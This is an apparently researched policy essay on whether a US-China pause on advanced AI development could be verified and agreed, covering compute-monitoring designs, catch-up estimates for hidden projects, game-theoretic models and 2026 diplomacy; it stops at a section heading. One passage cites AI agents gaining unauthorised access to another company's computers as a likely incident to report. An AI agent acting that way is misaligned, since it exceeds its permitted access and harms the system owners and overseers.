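A satellite image can show how big a data centre is, but the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more powerful model. Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation can't determine how the chips are being used, so the country that runs the site has to be able to prove it.

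The other three layers that Baker and colleagues describe are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a system based on the recording devices. Engineers could fit this system to existing data centres.

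1. A recorder on the cable that connects a group of AI machines to the outside world turns the traffic into hashes, short strings that identify data without revealing it.
2. The other country receives the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the declared computation, and check it against the rules. They release only a verdict in a form both countries have agreed beforehand.

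*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a recorder of this kind in more detail.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a fraction *p* of the recorded work breaks the rules, *n* checks will catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching a violation, whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion. A secret training run large enough to matter would probably take up much more than 0.1% of a site's work, so sampling ought to expose it if the recorders captured it.

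Cankaya argues that an imperfect verification system can be enough, because a government that wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. But that condition is harder to meet if the government expects cheating to bring permanent dominance.

Readers of the draft raised a more practical problem, false alarms. A failed check could mean cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake by the software that judges the results. If innocent faults are common, a country can pass off cheating as one, and if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement collapses. Cankaya acknowledges the problem and says the countries must agree on an investigation procedure, but leaves it for later. One reader replied that diplomats can't solve this, because the false-alarm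 rate depends on the detector and limits what any procedure could establish. That seems right, at least for complicated rules. It is simple to check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, which the design would leave partly to AI inspectors.

Simple rules would be easier to verify than subtle ones, and a ban on training would be easier to verify than regulation of it. Checks on inference, the everyday running of a finished model, are more developed than checks on training, and Cankaya suggests starting with inference checks and audits of finished models until the training checks are ready. Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors would mainly need to confirm that declared sites were running approved models. An agreement that allowed some training under safety rules would depend on the less developed training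 checks.

None of this helps with an undeclared data centre. When a reader pointed out that the design needs trusted chip tracking, Cankaya agreed and said this was more a political problem than a technical one.

### Inspection as a security risk

A government might refuse workable inspections because inspections intrusive enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is so Rare* (2020). Harack and colleagues, who call it the transparency-security tradeoff, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. They also cite the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no formal verification protocol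 partly because effective inspections could expose the civilian biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

In some ways, AI data centres are easier to open to inspectors than missile bases. An inspector sees the building's layout, the machines and the wiring, which is roughly what the inspection needs to cover. The valuable secrets are in the software and data, and a country can use hashes to commit to those without revealing them. Harack and colleagues note that earlier work judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering privacy-preserving methods like these.

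However, the countries then have to trust the devices that do the checking. American officials would worry about what a Chinese recorder was sending home, and vice versa. Building a chip that both sides trust may not be realistic. Cankaya points to three decades of attempts in nuclear arms control, which produced only extremely simple circuits that both sides could trust. He proposes instead that each country, and ideally a third party, supply its own computers. These would all process the same data in isolation, and nothing would leave unless their answers agreed. Both sides would then need to trust only simple parts, such as glass fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

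In theory, this greatly reduces the trade-off for commercial data centres. The sealed computers remain the most sensitive point because they would handle the models themselves, and Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits from them could matter. Military AI is harder still, because a rival who knows the location of every military chip knows what to attack. Harack and colleagues suggest further research on monitored containers at undisclosed locations. The designs therefore weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection without removing it. We won't know by how much until security agencies have tried to break a working system, and Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

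### How soon a system could be ready

Harack and colleagues found that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment in equipment. They also found that certain activities, above all the use of AI in weapons, will probably be hard to verify in detail for technical and political reasons, and that research and policy in the near term can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. A pause would require rules about computation in data centres. They concluded that states could not verify such rules in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

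They reached these conclusions under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency;
- algorithmic progress may be rapid;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

This makes their optimism about declared data centres more credible. But the first two assumptions also make small hidden sites more dangerous, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail at those sites.

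The components are at very different stages.

| Component | Current state | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, customs and financial records | Already in use for other purposes | Little, for large sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Short |
| Confidential computing, which lets chips process data their operators can't read | Available on some leading chips; resistance to attack by a state uncertain | Potentially short where chips support it |
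| Treaty-grade network recorders | Commercial recorders exist; the secure version is a design | Perhaps several months |
| Repeating an AI computation exactly | Proof of concept on a small model | None given |
| Data centre that rival states verify together | Design | Part of a scheme that could take a few years |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Design | Several years |

Most of these lead times come from Harack and colleagues and assume focused work, which would need funding. New chip features take longest because manufacturers must design them, produce the chips and replace much of the existing stock. Their report estimates that the complete system would take at least one year of serious work, and possibly a few, before it could operate at full scale.

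Costs are even less certain. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain unanswered about the difficulty, cost and time of installing their network-based scheme at scale. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy, but nobody has yet shown that engineers can meet these design requirements. In his draft, he also says the field lacks people and a shared idea of what to build.

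Export controls, which the United States already uses to restrict sales of advanced chips, could provide some practice in verifying limits on computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are, who has them and how they are being used, and argues that this would improve enforcement now and test methods for later international agreements. It describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established but audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as new.

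If governments wanted a pause before better verification technology was ready, they could use a cruder method. Koopmanschap and Barten describe gathering chips into monitored facilities, cutting the power wherever inspectors couldn't establish what the chips were doing, and checking that it stayed off. This would be enormously expensive, and governments are much less likely to agree to a complete shutdown of declared sites than to a moderate limit on them. But because much of the more elaborate equipment is meant to let permitted work continue, a shutdown may be verifiable years earlier.

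## Whether secret progress would defeat a pause

A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable AI every year, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which methods improve threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. A secret project could therefore catch up with a paused frontier without getting more chips.

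Negotiators could plan for this by lowering the limit on a schedule, but it might have to fall very fast. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold each year. Three years later, the agreement would have to ban runs above 10²⁴ operations to keep banning the same models. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which would need about eight years to break the original limit, could break the new one in about three days. If the compute needed instead halves every eight months, the limit would take more than six years to fall that far.

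Research is also harder to find than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China wasn't building new data centres, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret state project to improve algorithms on whatever chips had escaped monitoring. He compares this with the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which ran for years across many facilities because the treaty banning such weapons had no effective verification. AI researchers currently need a lot of compute for their experiments, which helps inspectors. But Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to establish with high confidence that nobody was doing illicit research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips.

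### How long a hidden project would need

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, a project with a fraction *f* of the frontier's compute draws level after

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g* years.

This assumes that the frontier stands still, that the secret project's chip supply doesn't change, and that its methods improve as fast as the whole field's did before the pause. If the leading project had a million H100s when it paused, a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, would have 1% to 10% as much compute.

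In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the frontier's compute would need about 2.2 years, or 3.3 halvings, to make the tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency required to match the frontier. A project with 1% would need about 4.4 years. Carlsmith relies on these figures. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the 10% project might need between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

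Most later estimates of how fast methods improve are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They measured how much capability rises with compute alone within three families of Llama models, then credited the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The three families give separate estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

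MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls sixteenfold each year, and an average using the author's own weights puts the fall at sixtyfold. This method suits the question of a hidden project rather well, because it measures how little compute a later developer needs to match a known result. However, a commenter on the forum version thought it overestimated progress, and newer models' scores may come partly from training aimed at the tests.

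Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a contributor to some of this research, compares the published estimates. The author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with 10% of frontier compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
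| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

A secret project that caught up with the frozen frontier would not necessarily cause a catastrophe if the countries had paused while they could still control their models. Suppose a dangerous system would take ten times the compute of the best model when the pause began. A project with 10% of that model's compute would then need a hundredfold improvement to build one, so the times in the last column would apply.

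### Would research slow down or speed up?

All these rates come from years when a large industry worked openly with a fast-growing supply of chips. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause cuts both capabilities work and the compute available for experiments. A small project can't easily make up for the lost compute, because some ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones.

Some evidence also suggests that better methods need large amounts of compute to deliver their gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. At 2023 compute levels, switching from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured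 gains on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from giving a few old ideas more compute, which a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips couldn't do.

These results imply that efficiency improves only about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10²³ operations, and that a project with 10% of the frontier's compute would need 2.9 years to catch up. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so both figures are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The results also suggest that progress comes in rare jumps, so a pause might last for years without one, or end early because of a single discovery.

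A hidden project could also benefit from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the frozen frontier models stayed in public use, a hidden project could train on their answers, though this would help it catch up much more than get ahead. Safety research could help too. Carlsmith worries that if an international body had to examine a country's methods before approving its next model, those methods would leak into its rivals' secret projects.

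The biggest uncertainty is AI that does AI research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of training, automated researchers could improve their successors faster and faster. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The author thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than not, because compute shortages would probably hold it back. But the author still gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in training efficiency in one year once AI research is automated. At that pace, a project with 1% of the frontier's compute would catch up in about five months.

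A hidden project would have to run its automated researchers on its own limited chips, so it probably couldn't match the pace of an unrestricted company. Still, a pause would probably be easier to maintain if it began before companies had automated their research.

### Gan's agreement with a clock

The catch-up figures leave out how the other country would react if it discovered the project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that reaction. Its central quantity is the response window, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive.

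In the example, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader's, and this learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The learning slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins at the same capability with more chips. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause, and to 5.74 months if it starts two years in. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be in time to stop a programme that began with the pause, but not one that began a year later. Better algorithms would also shorten the catch-up time, because halving the compute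 needed helps a secret programme roughly as much as doubling its chips.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Let *C* be the value to a country of mutual restraint, *T* the value of a breakout that its rival doesn't answer, and *R* the value of an open race. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheater gets *R* if they do so within a window of *w* months. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating when

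*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

Each country pays *ηm* for the monitoring, and will sign only if that is no more than *C* − *R*, its gain from cooperating. Both conditions can hold only if

*w* ≥ *η* ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / (*C* − *R*).

Gan sets *C* at 2.5, *T* at 3.2, *R* at 1 and *η* at 27, which makes the critical window 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, and after that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months and no agreement is possible even at the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan discusses, proposes a five-year pause.

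Month 18.9 comes from one author's illustrative calibration and is not a forecast. Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and describes the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs. The dates change a lot when the inputs do. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation ends in month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost an agreement could never begin.

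The model also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which an unanswered breakout is worth more than mutual restraint. In a stag hunt it is worth less, so *T* is smaller than *C*, the logarithm is negative, and a country that expects its rival to comply will comply without being monitored. It might still want inspections for reassurance. The clock is therefore a bigger problem for governments that see little danger in winning the race.

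Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but an agreement could limit that growth. In the model, if neither country's compute grew during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would start above 12 months and stay there. A pause that stops training but lets unmonitored chips accumulate is much weaker than one that also controls the chip supply. The agreement could also require both countries to do the same safety research. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the pause in the example from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

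### A few years or several decades

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps longer, if its limits on compute tightened over time. He thinks algorithmic progress is a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a pause lasting decades. He also expects the early years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research.

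Even a pause of a few years could be difficult to sustain on the later estimates. For a pause to last three years before a hidden project catches up, the project must have less than about 4% of the frontier's compute if compute requirements halve every eight months, or less than 0.1% if they fall tenfold a year. If the frontier project has a million H100s, those limits are 44,000 and 1,000 chips. Satellites would probably find a site with 44,000 chips unless a government hid it well, but current methods would miss one with 1,000.

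Secret progress is a strong objection to an indefinite pause that relies on limiting compute. It is a weaker objection to a pause of one to three years, particularly if tracking keeps the hidden stock of chips small and research slows down. The sceptic's premise that neither country can check the other's compliance well enough should specify how long the pause lasts, because checks that are good enough in the first year may be useless by the fifth.

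Sceptics can reply that governments would anticipate this, a possibility Carlsmith raises himself. If neither country can verify that the other has stopped improving its algorithms, each may continue in secret because it expects the other to. This secret race would limit how long the agreement could last, and governments that knew this might defect early or never sign. A scheduled end to the pause would ease the problem, because a secret programme that can't catch up before development restarts has much less to gain. On the 2024 estimate, a project with 10% of the frontier's compute would have to begin within the first nine months of a three-year pause to catch up before it ended.

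## Whether distrust between the United States and China rules out a deal

Suppose the United States and China would both prefer a three-year pause to a race, and inspectors could catch a secret programme in time for the other side to respond. The sceptic's next premise is that the two governments would still fail to agree, because neither would believe that the other intended to keep its word. This is a narrower claim than that they are rivals, since a government that expected to win the race could turn down a pause even if it trusted the other side.

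Better inspections can make up for some distrust. In the example built on Carlsmith's numbers, country A needed to be 46% or 84% confident in country B, depending on how much it feared losing. If A starts with confidence *p* instead of 50%, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, a clean report raises A's confidence to *p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)*d*].

| A's initial confidence in B | Detection rate needed to reach 46% | Detection rate needed to reach 84% |
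|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 81% |
| 10% | 87% | 98% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% |

A government that sees only a one in ten chance that its rival will comply could therefore still sign if the inspections were very good. At one in a hundred, the inspections would have to be almost perfect. But the formula assumes that A trusts the inspectors and their equipment. It also leaves out worries that no inspection can settle, such as what B's next leader will do or whether B proposed the pause to gain an advantage.

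### Signs of distrust

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best chip China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

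If China succeeds in making its own chips, a pause will become harder to verify, because inspectors would depend much more on Beijing's cooperation once Chinese factories supplied Chinese data centres. Trump said on 20 November that China would make its own chips if the United States stopped selling them, though he also said he would accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

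Accusations of theft add to the suspicion. In May 2026, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

American officials also say openly that they intend to stay ahead. Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Before the September summit in Washington, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected it to tighten its controls anyway. This commentary doesn't establish what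 Chinese leaders believe, but an official who agreed with it would probably see an American proposal for a pause as an attempt to stop China from catching up.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he reasons that the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

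McGuire's forecast supports the sceptics, but his reason has more to do with incentives than with trust. A pause would require China to stop while it was behind and the United States to give up the chance of a bigger lead. Either could refuse even if it were certain the other would comply. Incentives could also explain the chip controls and the talk of winning. The accusations of theft are better evidence of distrust because they concern whether the other side follows the rules, though they aren't about China breaking an AI agreement it had signed.

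### From Geneva to Washington

Despite their distrust, the United States and China have held talks on AI, with interruptions, since 2024. Officials first met in Geneva that May, under President Joe Biden, to discuss the risks of AI, but issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and TAG24 reported that little further cooperation had followed by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

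At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was less impressed because the leaders had signed nothing on AI and the licensed chips still weren't moving in September.

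The summit also showed how two governments can accept the same wording without agreeing on what it means. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), says the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared it with the Chinese account and concluded that the two sides meant different things by stability. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Such ambiguity helps leaders end a summit on good terms, but it would be dangerous in a pause, because each side could sincerely accuse the other of cheating when they had understood the rules differently.

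The first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Two months earlier, Quartz (2026) had named Bessent as the planned head of the American delegation. Giving the job to the Treasury secretary, who also handles the trade negotiations, suggests that the administration took the talks fairly seriously. It also makes it easier for a tariff dispute to disrupt the AI talks.

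At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it, The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed that their governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement two days later as part of an eight-point consensus, which the Indian newspaper Mint summarised.

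The two governments didn't agree on a name for the talks. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said both leaders had chosen the name. China's Foreign Ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it respected the American wording. So the American name doesn't mean the two governments have agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

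### What the incident channel would do

The channel is the most concrete agreement the two governments have reached on AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

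Several things would have to be in place before a warning could be sent:

- each country would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government;
- the governments would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other;
- each would probably need technical staff dedicated to the job.

This list comes from Triolo. The first item would be useful well beyond the channel, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't make credible promises about them.

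By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also describes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical accident in the other for an attack if they lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

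Military hotlines give another reason for caution. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, cutting off contact at the kind of moment when a hotline is supposed to help. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made only limited use of it afterwards. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful during tensions, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

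Military contacts have increased since the September summit. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and the two governments have agreed to finish preparing a memorandum on it. This was the working group's fourth meeting, according to China's defence ministry, cited in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The arrangement isn't specific to AI, but the same officers would have to deal with an AI incident that looked like an attack.

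### What November produced

On 10 November, Bessent set out the American position in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from his prepared remarks. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

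This agenda is more ambitious than an emergency telephone line. If American and Chinese engineers compared their tests, each government would learn what the other looks for and perhaps how worried it is. But China didn't mention testing or human command in its public summary of the September agreement, so these were American expectations and not yet joint commitments. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round.

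Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as saying that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

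Even Bessent's version is vague. He didn't define a major operation, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is arguably involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding between Trump and Xi, but thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

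On 19 November, Trump told the other leaders at APEC that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But a day later, back in Washington, he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". WGCU reported that he gave no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a private arrangement with Xi, though he may just as well have improvised them. In either case, it would be rash to assume that the American position is fixed or to treat the promise of guardrails as a commitment.

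The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks both sides may prefer to make progress first on easier subjects such as agricultural trade, because early results can build trust. This approach would leave contentious subjects, including AI and chip controls, for later.

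### What China's leaders appear to want

Chinese officials describe the talks with Washington as part of a wider programme for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" in September and said the United Nations should have a central role in a fairer global system (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large non-Western economies.

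These proposals are mostly about access and fairness. An agreement that restricted who could build advanced AI would have to overcome Chinese suspicion that it was another way to deny technology to poorer countries and to China itself. Xi's support for human control is more encouraging, but it commits him to very little, because a government that believes it can control a more powerful AI can promise human control and keep building.

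Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP in May that the two countries could start by sharing experience of managing AI's effects on society, including on youth employment, and that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That is probably sensible for a first conversation. But talks aimed at a pause would soon have to cover chips, because the verification proposals rely on counting them.

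It is uncertain whether China's leaders are racing to build superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Xi's enthusiasm for open-source models also fits poorly with a plan to reach superintelligence first and keep it from everyone else. But a country that is behind might promote open models to win allies and weaken its competitors, then keep its best systems secret once it had caught up. Public policy documents also wouldn't reveal a secret programme. The evidence supports the claim that China wants to close the gap with the United States, but doesn't establish that its leaders are racing to build superintelligence.

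Some advocates of restraint argue that trust matters less than it seems, because the Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that could remove the Party from power. The American government also wants to keep its power. Each government would therefore forbid uncontrollable AI at home, whatever the other did, and both would then want to stop everyone else from building it. This argument works if leaders in both countries believe that the next generation of AI would be uncontrollable. If they think their own engineers can probably control it but fear what the other side would do with it, the race continues.

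### What has been tested so far

Distrust between the United States and China has not prevented every agreement on AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the two governments agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, hold regular talks and create an incident channel, even as Washington tightened chip controls and each side accused the other of bad faith. But these talks have produced no limits on AI development, such as a cap on training runs, and no chip counts or inspections.

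Bessent's defence of the military understanding, that it had "nothing to do with competition", helps to explain why. A country can promise to warn a rival about a runaway agent, or to keep a human involved in launching an attack, without falling behind in the race. But a limit on development would require both countries to give up something they are competing for. Success with the easier agreements is therefore weak evidence that a pause is possible.

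The absence of a limit is also weak evidence that distrust makes one impossible. It would be stronger evidence if both governments had wanted a limit and failed to agree because neither believed the other, but that hasn't happened. Through most of 2026, Trump said he didn't want AI slowed down, and China's published proposals focus on access and human control. On this evidence, the immediate obstacle is that neither government is asking for a pause.

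Talks could still affect how much each side trusts the other. In a stag hunt, a government that understands the danger has its own reason to comply, so a government that learns its rival is truly frightened has reason to expect it to hold back. McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Discussing domestic measures would probably be more informative than discussing fears, because a government that planned to cheat would also say it was worried but would have less reason to impose costly rules on its own companies. If Beijing and Washington each required their developers to report dangerous incidents, and agreed on which ones to share with each other,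 they would have better evidence of each other's intentions than any summit has yet provided.

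## What past agreements between rivals show

The United States and China have never tried to negotiate a limit on AI development, so the best evidence on whether they could comes from other technologies. Advocates usually cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the arms treaties of the Cold War. Sceptics cite the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons and the failed 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives precedents for each article of its draft, but claims only that these precedents show similar mechanisms are feasible. Such mechanisms might still not work for AI.

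The dates below run from the first serious proposal or talks to the day the agreement took legal effect.

| Agreement | Who had to agree | How they checked | Proposal to force | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five naval powers | Spies and newspapers | 1921–1923 | Until the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan | United States and Soviet Union above all | International ownership and inspection | 1946, never in force | No agreement |
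| Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Each side's own instruments | 1954–1963 | Yes, among those three |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The two superpowers, then nearly everyone | International inspectors | 1958–1970 | Mostly |
| SALT I | United States and Soviet Union | Satellites | 1967–1972 | Largely, until later deals or withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The two superpowers, then nearly everyone | No formal system | 1968–1975 | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
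| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | Inspectors on site | 1980–1988 | Until the 2010s |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly every country | Reports on production and trade | 1982–1989 | Yes, despite smuggling |

The median time for the seven agreements that took effect is about seven years. But the starting dates are debatable, and much of that time passed before both sides wanted a deal. The final talks on the test ban, for example, took less than two weeks.

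### Limits that rivals could check from a distance

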